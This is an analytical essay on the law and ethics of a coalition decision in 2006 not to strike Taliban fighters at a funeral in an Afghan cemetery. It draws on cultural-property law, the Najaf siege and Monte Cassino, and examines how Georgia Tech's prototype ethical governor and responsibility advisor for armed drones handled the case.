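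No rule protects a funeral as such. The duty to bury the dead respectfully protects the bodies, not the mourners. Additional Protocol I comes closest to protecting the people who do this work. It encourages the parties to agree on teams to recover the dead, and protects those teams while they do nothing else. But it applies to wars between states, and nobody reported any such agreement in July 2006. An enemy can lawfully kill fighters who are carrying out a duty that the law itself imposes, which may seem perverse. But the same is true of a soldier who brings food to prisoners, even though the law requires armies to feed them. Medics have immunity because treaties explicitly grant it, and no treaty grants it to fighters at a burial.

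The bombing of Governor Taniwal's funeral that September was illegal for a different reason. It was directed at civilians, who had gathered to bury a civilian official, and it would have been just as illegal in a market.

### Precautions

Article 7 of the Second Protocol sets out an attacker's duties toward cultural property that is not his target. He must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not itself cultural property, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize incidental damage to such property. He must not attack if he expects the damage to be excessive, and must cancel or suspend an attack if he discovers this once it is under way. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it accepts the general rules on precautions and proportionality, which cover all civilian objects, including ordinary graves.

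An attacker who may need to cancel an attack has to choose a weapon and give orders that allow it to be stopped. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that Allied crews who bombed military targets in Rome during the Second World War had strict instructions to bring their bombs home if they could not see the target. Commanders also gave these missions to experienced American crews, whose aircraft were more accurate than the British ones.

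O'Keefe and colleagues also describe a case from the war in Mali in 2013, when insurgents occupied a house beside Timbuktu's Djinguereber mosque, a World Heritage monument. An airstrike could have damaged the mosque, so the government side used a 122 mm howitzer, positioned to hit only the house. The plan worked and the mosque survived, so the insurgents gained nothing by choosing a house beside a monument.

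Planners record such precautions in advance in two kinds of list. A no-strike list contains places they have ruled out as targets. A restricted-target list contains lawful targets that forces may attack only under conditions, such as using a particular weapon, often because something protected is nearby. A shrine belongs on the no-strike list, and an ammunition dump across the road from it on the restricted-target list. Fighters move, so they fit neither list well. An instruction not to strike a cemetery covers the cemetery as an object, and a planner who reads it as "do not strike anyone in this cemetery" is wrongly extending it to people.

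In July 2006 the obvious precaution was to wait until the men had moved away from the graves. The law requires only feasible precautions, and according to Articles of War an attacker does not have to choose a less harmful method if it would mean losing military advantage. Commanders who expected the men to scatter could therefore have argued that they had no duty to wait.

### Weighing a monument against a military gain

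O'Keefe and colleagues stress that, under the proportionality rule, damage to heritage is a question "not just of cubic metres", because the same bomb does far more harm to a tiled medieval dome than to a concrete wall of the same size. They conclude that only a very considerable advantage, and in many cases an overwhelming one, can justify an attack likely to damage cultural property. The rule itself is less demanding, since it forbids only "excessive" damage.

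Their best example is from the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq parked two fighter aircraft beside the ancient ziggurat, or temple tower, at Ur. Coalition commanders left the aircraft alone. They reasoned that the aircraft were already out of action, with no runway or servicing equipment nearby, so destroying them would achieve little for the risk to the temple. This is a clear application of the rule, but an easy one, because a strike offered almost no military advantage. We can't infer from it what the commanders would have done if the aircraft had been ready to take off.

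Armed forces can estimate physical damage quite well. A collateral damage estimate accounts for the weapon's accuracy and blast radius, its flight path, the building materials and the distance to anything protected. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to include the cultural importance of nearby sites too, and suggest that planners record each site's importance relative to others. Such a ranking would help a planner choosing between two routes or two targets. But it would not show how many enemy fighters a minaret is worth, and no treaty or court has set a ratio between the two.

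There is no agreed way to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage either, but a planner can at least count deaths, whereas heritage has no natural unit. Its value also depends on who is judging. The graves of a village may mean everything to forty families and nothing to an art historian, while an expert may treasure an earthwork that local people plough around. The 1954 Convention states that damage to any people's cultural property damages the heritage of all mankind, which is a reason to take the loss seriously but doesn't establish how much weight to give it. A ruined shrine is often irreplaceable, whereas the enemy can recruit new fighters and an attacker who holds off may get another chance to strike the same ones.

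The advantage of a strike is also uncertain. Lieutenant-Colonel David Burbridge, writing in the NATO Legal Gazette's *Cultural Property Protection* (2017), cites a study of Afghan villages between 2004 and 2009. In the three months after military forces damaged a village's cultural site, intentionally or not, insurgent attacks there were 33 percent above average. The damage may not have caused the increase, since forces are more likely to damage sites where fighting is already getting worse. But a commander who expected such a reaction would have reason to rate the strike's advantage lower.

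### The same men in a graveyard and in a shrine

The place and the weapon both affect the legal result. Suppose that about 190 fighters and no civilians have gathered in an open graveyard with recent graves. In a second case, the same group has gathered in a historic shrine that they are not using for military purposes. In either case, the attacker can fire a Hellfire missile with a warhead of about 9 kilograms or drop a bomb of about 900 kilograms.

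| | Small missile | Large bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Open graveyard | Breaks some headstones. Almost certainly lawful. | Destroys many graves. Probably lawful, unless a smaller weapon would achieve as much. |
| Historic shrine | Damages part of the building. Lawful only if the gain is large and the damage limited. | Brings the building down. Probably an illegal attack on the shrine, and probably excessive even as incidental damage. |

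A smaller weapon can reduce the expected military gain as well as the expected damage, so it does not always make a strike easier to justify. A Predator carries two Hellfires, which could not have killed 190 men spread over several rows. This hardly matters in the graveyard, because a few headstones weigh little against even a dozen fighters, but an attacker who expected to kill only a dozen men in the shrine might find it hard to justify wrecking a medieval prayer hall.

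The table also leaves out the civilians. A large bomb can kill people hundreds of metres away, so if there were houses near the graveyard, the danger to the people in them would probably settle the matter before anyone considered the graves.

### What the defender owes

The party holding a protected place also has duties. The ban on using cultural property in ways likely to expose it to damage covers more than the sniper in the minaret. O'Keefe and colleagues apply it to troops who retreat behind a historic building so that the enemy must fire through it, and to the German defensive line around the abbey of Monte Cassino in the Second World War. Iraq broke the same rule by parking its aircraft at Ur, since the ban also covers a site's immediate surroundings. The defender must also, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from cultural property and move portable heritage to safety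 or protect it where it is.

The Taliban probably did not break any of these rules at the funeral, even if the cemetery was cultural property. Although a gathering of 190 fighters can draw fire onto a cemetery, they were using it for its normal purpose, and the rules can hardly require an armed group to bury its dead somewhere else.

Even if the defender breaks the rules, the attacker must still check that the site has become a military objective, take precautions and weigh the damage. The text that the Oireachtas reprinted also forbids reprisals against cultural property, so one side may not shell a shrine to punish the other for shelling one. The reason is that the people whose heritage is at stake are usually not the ones who put fighters there.

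The 1954 Convention makes one exception, for the handful of places under its older special protection. If one side breaks the rules on such a place, article 11 releases the other side from the duty to respect the place's immunity while the breach continues. Where possible, the other side must first ask for the breach to stop.

### Najaf, 2004

The shrine of Imam Ali in the Iraqi city of Najaf is one of the holiest places in Shia Islam. Wadi al-Salam, one of the largest cemeteries in the world, is next to it. In the summer of 2004, fighters from the Mahdi militia, which followed the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, were in both.

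The militia had risen against the US-led coalition that spring, and a truce in June left it in control of the city. According to Marine Corps University's *An-Najaf*, the coalition command then barred its own troops from entering the shrine and the cemetery without permission from the highest US military authority in Iraq. This order was stricter than the law, and it created a refuge for the militia. Militiamen came out to kidnap, torture and kill policemen and officials, then went back in, where nobody could pursue them.

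Fighting broke out in early August, after US patrols drove past Sadr's house. Marine Corps News' *Marines Strike Back at Muqtada Militia forces* (2004) reported that on 5 August militiamen attacked marines and Iraqi forces from the shrine and the cemetery. Sadr's spokesman accused the marines of breaking the truce. The marines fought in the cemetery for two days. The 11th Marine Expeditionary Unit's *11th MEU battles anti-Iraqi forces in An Najaf* described the cemetery as about five kilometres long and three wide, with catacombs and mausoleums several storeys high where the militia could hide men and weapons.

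The coalition defended the assault on the grounds that the militia had stored arms in the cemetery and launched attacks from it, which made it "a legitimate military objective". Headquarters Marine Corps' *Najaf Cemetery No Enemy Sanctuary, Marine Commander Says* (2004) summarized the coalition's news release on 10 August. This is the argument for attacking the place itself, and it was sound for the mausoleums from which militiamen were shooting and the catacombs where they kept their weapons. It was much too broad for the whole cemetery, which covers fifteen square kilometres and consists of separate tombs, thousands of which held neither fighters nor weapons.

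After the cemetery battle, coalition commanders relaxed their limits on fire elsewhere in the city but kept the shrine as an exclusion zone, which the militia exploited, according to the Marine Corps Association. The Pluralism Project's *Shi'ites Worldwide Warn U.S. Against Attacking Iraq Shrine* (2004) reports that by 12 August, US officers were saying the governor of Najaf had given them permission to strike the mosque if necessary. His consent could not make the shrine a military objective or remove the need to look for alternatives, though it may have mattered politically.

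US forces surrounded the shrine instead. The Washington Times (2004) reported tanks and snipers close to it on 22 August and an air strike on the Old City that night. An aide to Sadr claimed that shrapnel had hit the golden dome, a minaret and the outer wall, and the US military did not immediately comment. If he was right, this was incidental damage from attacks on targets beside the shrine, and whether it was lawful depended on the precautions US forces took and what they expected the strikes to achieve.

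The siege ended after 22 days. The Christian Science Monitor's *End of the siege* reported that Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most senior Shia cleric, called tens of thousands of pilgrims to the city and brokered a withdrawal by both sides. The shrine was still standing, but the militia had left it safely instead of surrendering. So a commander could have argued that the siege did not bring an advantage similar to that of an assault, and that an assault would therefore have been lawful. He would have had to make that argument about one of the most revered buildings in the Muslim world, without knowing that Sistani would step in.

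Two years before the Afghan funeral, American commanders sent troops to attack fighters in a sacred cemetery in Najaf and publicly defended this as lawful. They evidently did not share the view, later expressed by the Georgia Tech researchers, that the law protects fighters because they are in such a place. But the militiamen in Najaf were shooting from among the tombs, and the men at the funeral were not shooting at anyone. So an American lawyer who wanted to approve a strike on the funeral could not have reused the Najaf argument that the cemetery was a military objective, and would have had to argue that only the men were the target.

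## If the strike would be lawful, is it right?

A strike on the men at the funeral would probably have been lawful. But a lawful strike can still be unwise or wrong, and the US military accepts this. *From Kyoto to Baghdad to Tehran* (Sagan, 2022) reports that the *Law of War Manual* allows commanders to spare cultural property for strategic or policy reasons even when the law would let them harm it. Similarly, the Defense Department told Congress that the law permitted an attack on the Iraqi aircraft at Ur and that the commander declined, partly out of respect for cultural property.

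### Heritage against lives

Sparing the Taliban to protect a graveyard would have left other people in danger, because some of the men would have fought again. Whether anyone could justify this depends partly on whether heritage can be weighed against human lives at all.

Many people who work to protect heritage reject the comparison. Irina Bokova, a former head of UNESCO, said there was no need to choose between saving lives and saving heritage because the two are inseparable. The philosophers Frowe and Matravers reply in *Conflict and Cultural Heritage* (2019) that the choice comes up all the time. For example, if the law forbids soldiers to use a listed site, they may have to fight from a more exposed position and run a higher risk of death to protect a building.

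Matthes (2018) shows in *Saving Lives or Saving Stones?* that "inseparable" can mean several things. It might mean that attacks on heritage are evidence that a genocide is under way, or lead to one, or are part of one. None of these meanings applies to the cemetery, because the coalition was not trying to wipe out a people or its culture. "Inseparable" might also mean that protecting heritage happens to save lives, which is a claim about consequences and needs evidence.

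Matthes describes two extreme views on whether lives or heritage matter more when they conflict. On the humanitarian view, it is wrong to use any resources to save monuments while people are dying. On the antiquarian view, an irreplaceable work of art can matter more than a person. The British writer Harold Nicolson took the antiquarian view in 1944, writing that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if it meant the death of his sons. He argued that the irreplaceable matters more than the replaceable, but Matthes replies that people are irreplaceable too.

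The philosopher Janna Thompson takes a position between these two. She argues that protecting civilians means keeping them alive and also protecting what makes their lives worth living. She concludes that commanders should be prepared to risk some lives, including civilian ones, to save works that exemplify the achievements of a civilization.

Frowe and Matravers doubt that the argument can go so far. They think heritage is plausibly valuable because it makes people's lives go better, but so do many things that nobody may kill to protect. A man whose boss is about to dismiss him unfairly could lose his income and his sense of who he is, but he may not attack her to keep his job. Their later book, *Stones and lives* (2024), argues that heritage is "not morally special" and must be balanced against other goods, including human life.

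In *Risking Civilian Lives to Avoid Harm to Cultural Heritage?* (2020), Bülow answers Thompson more directly. He imagines a commander who can reach his objective by two routes with about the same chance of success. One would bring the fighting close to an isolated heritage site, and the other close to civilians. Bülow thinks the commander should normally take the route past the heritage site, because the civilians have done nothing to lose their right not to be put in serious danger, and the commander cannot assume they would accept it, even if many of them love the site.

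Bülow argues that the benefits of a great monument to millions of people over the centuries cannot add up to outweigh a person's death. The argument uses a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, under which my interest counts against your life only if I would be allowed to protect that interest instead of saving you. I may refuse to give up my legs to save a stranger, so if enough people would lose their legs, their loss could outweigh one death. But I may not let a stranger die so that I can keep visiting a cathedral, so those visits count for nothing against a death. Bülow allows that very small risks may be different, because a claim not to face a tiny chance of death is much weaker than a claim not to be killed.

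The test is persuasive for the two routes, but it seems to rule out too much if we apply it everywhere. Matthes mentions an international fund for heritage in war zones that was expected to reach at least $100 million. By one charity's estimate, the same money could save more than 33,000 lives if donors spent it on preventing malaria. If enjoying a monument can never be weighed against a life, the fund is indefensible, and so are most museums. The natural reply is that putting people in danger is worse than failing to save them.

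A commander who held his fire at the cemetery would not have put anyone in danger himself, but would have failed to stop the Taliban from doing so. Bülow's argument therefore does not show that sparing the men was wrong. But unlike a museum donor, a commander has a duty to protect his own soldiers and the Afghans he was sent to defend, so he needs a better reason for letting their enemies go than a donor needs for giving money to a museum.

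### Eisenhower's order and Monte Cassino

Eisenhower's order of 29 December 1943, which contains the warning about necessity and convenience, is also a well-known statement that lives come first. In a choice between a famous building and his soldiers, he wrote, "our men's lives count infinitely more and the building must go." But he added that in many cases commanders could spare monuments without harming their operations, and he told senior commanders to find out where the monuments were.

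Less than seven weeks later, after Eisenhower had left for Britain, the Allied commanders in Italy had to decide whether to bomb the abbey of Monte Cassino. Saint Benedict had founded it in the sixth century on a hill above the road to Rome. By February 1944 the hill was part of the German defensive line, and American troops had already suffered heavy losses trying to take it. Many Allied soldiers believed that the Germans were watching them from the abbey. Two American generals flew over it and thought they saw a radio aerial and German soldiers. General Mark Clark, who commanded the American army there, opposed the bombing, but the general whose troops were about to attack the hill insisted on it. On 15 February, more than 200 bombers destroyed the abbey.

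Historians now generally accept that no German troops were inside the abbey. The Germans had dug in on the slopes outside. The bombs killed many Italian civilians who had taken refuge in the building. The bombing gained the Allies almost nothing, because their infantry was not ready to attack in force straight afterwards and German soldiers moved into the ruins, which gave them excellent cover. The assaults of the following days failed, and Polish troops finally took the abbey on 18 May.

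Monte Cassino is not evidence that an abbey is worth more than soldiers, because bombing the abbey did not save soldiers' lives. The commanders were wrong about who was inside and failed to follow up the bombing on the ground. Someone who cared only about soldiers' lives should also have opposed the bombing if he had known these facts. So it is only partly fair for Thompson to blame the destruction on the belief that people are infinitely more precious than buildings.

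But Thompson is right that the word "infinitely" is dangerous. If a soldier's life is worth infinitely more than any building, then even a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one soldier justifies destroying an abbey, and it hardly matters whether the enemy is inside. The rest of Eisenhower's order guards against this by making commanders ask whether they really have to choose between the building and their soldiers' lives. If the order gave those lives a finite weight, however large, commanders would also have to ask how likely the attack is to save anyone.

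At Monte Cassino, soldiers were dying below the abbey while their commanders argued, whereas the men in the Afghan cemetery posed a future danger. But the commanders had much less to lose by striking the cemetery, because a village graveyard has less cultural importance than the abbey.

### The graves and the mourners

Thompson's argument does not apply to a row of recent graves, because they do not exemplify the achievements of a civilization. The interest of later generations is also weak, since nothing suggests that anyone outside the district would have missed the headstones. The remaining reason to spare the graves is their value to the families who buried people there.

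That value can be considerable even when historians see nothing of interest. Getty's *Military Perspectives and Costs*, the record of a meeting on heritage in war, describes early findings from 50 interviews with people from Iraq and Syria. Some cared more about restoring their local places of worship than about the famous ancient ruins. Others thought heritage was a distraction, and one person from Kirkuk wanted hospitals, schools and water, not an old minaret. They were discussing what to rebuild, not when soldiers should hold their fire, but their answers suggest that a planner cannot assume local people agree on what a place is worth.

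Disturbing graves can quickly cause a dispute with local people. *Practicing the Art of War While Protecting Cultural Heritage* (Beitler and Dugan, 2022) includes an American lieutenant's account of a case in Kabul in 2013, when builders working on police stations dug into a cemetery that most local people had not known about. Residents arrived almost at once, upset and demanding compensation. The local contractor moved the bodies, paid an imam to consecrate the new site and spent $200 on lunch for the bystanders. That seems to have settled the matter, although residents would surely have found a missile strike harder to forgive.

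Damage to graves is therefore a real loss, but people can repair much of it. Frowe and Matravers argue in *Compensation for Damaged Heritage* that people are wronged and owed compensation when damage to heritage in war makes their lives go significantly worse. If so, the coalition might have owed the families new headstones and a proper reburial even after a lawful strike. It could have provided both, so the graves alone give only a weak reason to let a large enemy force escape.

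The funeral gives a stronger reason not to attack. The men were exposed because they were attending a burial, which nearly everyone, including their enemies, regards as a duty. Attacking them there would have taken advantage of that duty. It would also have harmed the dead man's family, who may have had no part in the war, by disrupting his burial. And if armies routinely attack funerals, people on every side become afraid to bury their dead.

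A strike on a funeral would harm the family and damage a practice that people need most in wartime. A sceptic can answer that soldiers often exploit human needs, as when they attack men who are asleep or eating. The sceptic is right that a fighter who dies beside a grave loses no more than one who dies on the road home, but that does not address the harm to the family or the practice. The Taliban's side showed no such restraint when a bomber attacked Governor Taniwal's funeral that September, but that attack does not cancel what the other side owes to mourners. Sagan argues that armies should protect heritage even when they expect nothing in return, and the same reasoning seems to apply to funerals.

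It would be even worse for a commander to kill one man so that his comrades would gather in the open for the burial. The commander would be planning to exploit their grief, whereas a crew that came across a funeral by chance would only be taking an opportunity. Nobody suggested that the coalition planned the July 2006 gathering this way, although its troops had probably killed the men being buried.

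Respect for mourners is mainly a reason to wait, and waiting sometimes does no harm. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* describes an American drone crew that followed a senior terrorist in north-eastern Afghanistan in early 2015 while he walked with a boy who seemed to be his son. The crew waited until the man was alone, then killed him without harming the boy. At the cemetery, waiting meant losing the target, so respecting the funeral might lead to other people being harmed.

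### The people the fighters might kill later

The soldiers' relatives who criticized the decision in 2006 had a serious point. The decision protected an hour or two of mourning at the cemetery but put soldiers' lives at risk. Nobody knows how many people the men went on to kill, but if one in twenty of them later killed one person, sparing all 190 led to nine or ten deaths. It is hard to argue that a peaceful funeral is worth that many lives.

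But the critics compared the decision with a strike that a Predator's two missiles could not have carried out. If the missiles had killed 20 men, then on the same assumption the strike would have saved one life. The number could have been much higher if leaders were present, as the officers believed, or if other aircraft had been close enough to join. It could have been lower, because the Taliban could recruit replacements and other coalition troops may have killed some of the men in the heavy fighting that September. So the argument from future victims is strong in principle, but it depends on facts that none of the critics had.

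In an experiment described in the Getty record, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans about an attack on a chemical store in an Afghan village. An artillery strike would kill 200 Afghan civilians and no Americans, while a special forces raid would kill five Americans and no civilians. Just over half preferred the raid. Some of those who preferred the artillery strike admitted they did not think it was ethical. If so many Americans would not give up five soldiers to save 200 civilians, the public's anger about sparing 190 enemy fighters for the sake of a graveyard is not surprising. But those respondents' doubts show that what the public supports can differ from what is right.

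Critics can also argue that the enemy will learn to hide wherever troops hold back. In Najaf, the order that kept coalition troops out of the shrine and the cemetery gave the militia a base for kidnapping and murder. A funeral is a poor base, though, because fighters cannot stay long and have to stop acting like mourners to do anything useful. A rule against attacking people during a burial therefore gives them an hour of safety, while a rule against attacking anyone in a cemetery gives them a refuge for as long as they like. If NBC's sources described the rule correctly, the coalition's was closer to the broader one, and the news stories of September 2006 disclosed it to the Taliban. The incentive argument is a good reason to narrow such a rule and keep its details secret, but a much weaker reason to attack a funeral.

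### Does restraint help to win wars?

Commanders may find it easier to accept restraint if it also helps them win. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Preservation of Cultural Heritage in Conflict Zones* argues that the purely moral case is of limited use to commanders who face hard decisions with lives at risk. The strategic case for restraint is that damage to sacred places turns the population against the force that caused it. Beitler and Dugan, who teach at the US Military Academy, point out that destroying a mosque can set off a reaction with strategic consequences even when the mosque is a lawful target.

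They illustrate this thinking with a case from Afghanistan in 2006, the year of the cemetery. Special forces wanted to raid a village at midnight to capture a Taliban bombmaker who had killed at least two of their team. Lieutenant General Karl Eikenberry, who led the coalition command there, objected that helicopters overhead and searches of the women's quarters would traumatize the village, and that someone else would replace the bombmaker within a month. He suggested catching the man on the road. None of the reports about the cemetery connects Eikenberry with the decision in that case, but his objection shows that senior officers were already weighing how villagers would react against the benefit of capturing a dangerous enemy.

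The evidence for the strategic case is thin. The best evidence is the rise in insurgent attacks that Burbridge cites, which may have had other causes. Sagan, who favours protecting heritage, calls the evidence "quite anecdotal" compared with the research on civilian casualties. That research influenced policy in Afghanistan, where General Stanley McChrystal encouraged what he called courageous restraint and gave certificates to soldiers who took personal risks to avoid killing civilians. Its findings may not apply to damaged headstones.

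Predictions about anger can also support either striking a site or sparing it. In 1945, according to Sagan, the American planners choosing atomic bomb targets thought that destroying Kyoto, Japan's ancient capital, would weaken Japanese support for the war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to spare the city for its art and history, but he also told President Truman that destroying it would leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union. Both arguments relied on the Japanese people's love of Kyoto. Truman agreed with Stimson, but Sagan finds no clear evidence that sparing the city had important strategic effects.

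A strike would have angered the dead men's relatives wherever it happened, so the strategic case for holding fire at the cemetery depends on the extra anger that attacking a burial would have caused. There would probably have been some, and the Taliban would have exploited it. Holding fire won the coalition little credit, since few Afghans can have known about it before the picture came out in September. Its main benefit was avoiding a scandal, and nobody can measure that benefit because the scandal never happened.

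These arguments make the decision to hold fire reasonable, but the graves, which a label such as "cultural property" emphasises, were the weakest reason for it. The better reasons were the funeral, the chance that relatives and neighbours were standing among the fighters, and the modest number of men a Predator could have killed. If several aircraft had been overhead and the officers had identified senior leaders with no civilians nearby, the case for striking the same sacred place would have been much stronger.

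### What an advisor should say about a lawful strike

An advisor that reports only "lawful" leaves out most of these considerations, and a tired operator may read the word as approval. It should say that the law permits the strike but does not require it. If there is also an order to engage, the advisor should identify the order and who gave it, so that the operator does not mistake a commander's wish for a legal duty.

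The advisor can also show facts that bear on whether the strike is wise, for example that the men appear to be burying someone or that the aircraft carries only two missiles. But it should not combine them into a score. There is no agreed figure for what a funeral is worth, and a single number would hide a moral judgement that the commander has to make and answer for.

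## How did the Georgia Tech software decide the case?

The Georgia Tech researchers ran the cemetery case through two programs. The ethical governor, which can block a robot's weapons, stopped the attack because the target was near a cultural landmark. The responsibility advisor, which briefs a person before a mission, displayed both an obligation to fire and a prohibition on firing. Both results depend on one coded rule, which differs from the law in several ways.

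Ronald Arkin built the governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, and the advisor with Duncan and Alan Wagner. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes both as products of a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. The project began in July 2006, the month of the funeral. Both programs were prototypes, and the demonstrations used a simulated drone. Arkin cautioned in a 2007 technical report that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

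### How the governor stores a rule

The governor is named after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within a safe speed. It checks each response ρ that the robot's control system proposes before the response can reach the weapons. If ρ is in P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, the set of all unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with the "null response", which means that the robot does not fire.

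Coded rules determine which responses belong to the set. The governor stores each rule as a record, and the record that decided the cemetery case looks roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
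| Active | Yes |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The two descriptions and the origin are there for human readers. The program applies the logical form, which is true whenever the drone has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. This is a different rule from the full description, which tells an operator not to attack a shrine, while the program blocks attacks on anyone near the shrine. The logical form also doesn't define "close", so another part of the software has to set the distance beforehand.

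The governor stores rules from the laws of war in long-term memory, and the design requires special permission from two people to change them. It stores rules of engagement in short-term memory, which planners refill for each mission. If NBC's sources were right that the rules of engagement protected the cemetery in 2006, the researchers stored a commander's restriction as a law of war. The commander who issued it could have lifted it with an order, but he would have needed a second person's agreement to change it in the software.

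### From the funeral to the suppression signal

Before applying any rule, the software converts sensor data and mission information into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It does this again each time the control system proposes an attack. It then takes these steps, provided that the mission has authorization to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a human has accepted responsibility:

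1. If the drone has not identified the target with enough certainty, it does not fire.
2. The governor checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
3. If no prohibition applies, the governor checks the obligations. If none of them requires an attack, it blocks the attack.
4. If at least one obligation requires an attack, the governor searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with the least harm. It checks the prohibitions again for each position.
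5. It permits the attack only if the remaining harm is acceptable for a target of that importance.

The third step is unusual because the law permits attacks on enemy fighters but does not require them. Arkin and colleagues argue that a machine should use lethal force only when its orders oblige it to, so that it does not kill people merely because it may. The mission's planners must therefore write obligations broad enough to cover every target they want attacked, such as all enemy convoys. Whenever such a target is near a protected place, both an obligation and a prohibition will apply.

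In the cemetery scenario, the drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. It finds a gathering of enemy soldiers (a "muster") at a funeral. They are inside a kill zone, an area where the mission allows attacks. For the demonstration, the researchers set the control system to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so it proposes one here.

The software then produces four statements: the target is within the kill zone, the drone has identified it, it is near a cultural landmark, and it is a muster. The governor compares these with its prohibitions. The prohibition on attacks outside the mission's boundaries does not apply, but the cultural rule does, because both halves of its condition are true. The governor therefore sends a suppression signal to the component that controls access to the weapons and reports to the planning system which rule caused the block. The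 drone continues its mission without firing.

The governor stopped at the second step, so it never evaluated the obligation to attack. It would have given the same answer if nobody had ordered the drone to attack musters. It also didn't calculate whether a missile would damage any graves. The designers had put the prohibition check before the obligation check, so a prohibition always overrode an obligation and the governor never compared the two.

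### A convoy beside a hospital

In a second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. None of the prohibitions applies at first, even though the hospital is close, so the governor checks the obligations. It finds "Enemy convoys must be engaged" and starts looking for a weapon.

The researchers gave each weapon a set of invented figures. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

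| Weapon | Chance of destroying the target | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb (500 lb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The governor begins with the most effective weapon and tries different release positions. If every position breaks a rule or causes too much harm, it moves on to a less effective weapon. An equally hypothetical table sets the limit on harm, using a scale of military necessity from 1 to 5:

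| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The researchers rated the targets in this area at 2. The governor rejected one position for the bomb because the circle of building damage reached the hospital, and damaging medical facilities was prohibited. It also rejected positions that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would have been too great for such a target. It finally approved the attack with the bomb in a position that spared both buildings, although people in the taxi might die.

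These figures are hard to take literally. The bomb can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, and a hospital a short distance from the convoy would probably be within that range. The demonstration still treated the taxi as the remaining danger to civilians. Perhaps the model counts people indoors as safe as long as the building is standing.

In one scenario the drone may drop a 500-pound bomb close to a hospital if the blast does not damage the building, but in the other it may not fire even a chain gun at men near a graveyard. Yet the law protects hospitals and their patients much more strongly than a village cemetery. The governor's logic did not require this difference. It arose because the programmers wrote one rule to test for damage and the other to test for proximity.

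### Testing the cemetery for damage

If the programmers had written the cultural rule like the hospital rule, so that it blocked an attack only when the weapon would damage the cemetery, the result would have depended on where the men were standing. In the researchers' table, a Hellfire damages structures within 10 feet (about 3 metres), so it could hardly hit men among the graves without breaking some headstones, and the governor would still block the attack. If the men were on clear ground at the edge, the governor could permit it. The caption to the map that Arkin and colleagues used for the advisor puts the cemetery on the right and the muster on the left, so in that version the men may have been outside the cemetery.

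The programmers could also have counted damage to the graves as collateral damage, as they did with the apartment building. With a military necessity of 2, the governor would have accepted low damage. The bomb would probably have failed this test, because it damages structures up to 500 feet away and would have torn up much of the graveyard. But a Hellfire that broke a few headstones would probably have passed. If the mission also obliged the drone to attack musters, as the advisor's version did, the drone would have fired.

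This last version is the closest to the law on ordinary graves, and it reverses the answer that the researchers regarded as correct.

### What the advisor displayed

The responsibility advisor runs in five steps before the drone takes off. The user first enters his name, military identification number and the date of his latest training, and a server checks whether he may run the mission. He then chooses a mission from a library that a commander has already approved.

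In the third step, the advisor displays the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, and the user must click a box to confirm that he knows each one. He then sees related cases from the news, each with a summary, the laws that apply and a rating of its relevance. The fourth step does the same for prohibitions. Finally, the user types his name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

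The five steps give the user no way to say that an obligation and a prohibition conflict, as they did in the cemetery test. He can only accept both or abandon the mission. Accepting both does no harm if a governor controls the weapon, because the governor will apply the prohibition. But Arkin and colleagues suggest that the advisor might also serve people who fly a drone by remote control, as the crew did in 2006. Those people would have to resolve the conflict themselves.

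The fourth step has another problem. The advisor displays only prohibitions that are new or have changed since the user's training, because the user should already know the older ones. A well-trained user could therefore see the obligation to fire on the screen but have to recall the prohibition from memory. If the user were tired or in a hurry, the obligation on the screen would probably be more vivid.

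Because an experimenter played the user, the test shows very little about how real users would react. The researchers said further experiments would compare advised and unadvised users to see whether the advisor made people follow the law more often. According to the final report Arkin sent to the Army that September, the team had built and demonstrated the advisor, but the report gives no results from such a comparison.

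The researchers' other test case casts doubt on their use of the 2006 event as "ground truth". It comes from a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three men planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. The researchers treated the real decision as the correct answer in the cemetery case but not in this one, because they judged that the people involved in the helicopter case had probably broken the law. In both cases they chose the correct answer by their own reading of the law, so the 2006 event could not confirm that reading.

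### The coded rule and the legal rule

The full description of the coded rule closely follows article 27 of the Hague Regulations, but it leaves out the words "as far as possible" and the exception for buildings in military use. Article 27 does not list cemeteries, so the programmers must have decided separately that a cemetery was a cultural landmark.

The coded rule also doesn't test whether the place has become a military objective or whether there is a feasible alternative, and it has no exception for imperative military necessity. If a sniper is firing from a minaret, the governor will block every shot at him, whereas the law would allow soldiers to shoot him and might allow them to attack the minaret. Because the rule applies to targets near a landmark, it would have blocked the howitzer attack in Timbuktu that spared the Djinguereber mosque.

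The rule may be too weak when a target is far enough from a monument to fall outside the proximity test but close enough for a large bomb to wreck the monument. The governor would count the damage to the monument as ordinary structural damage, as it would for any other building. If the target's military necessity were 5, the table would allow even high damage, although losing a famous shrine might be excessive under the law.

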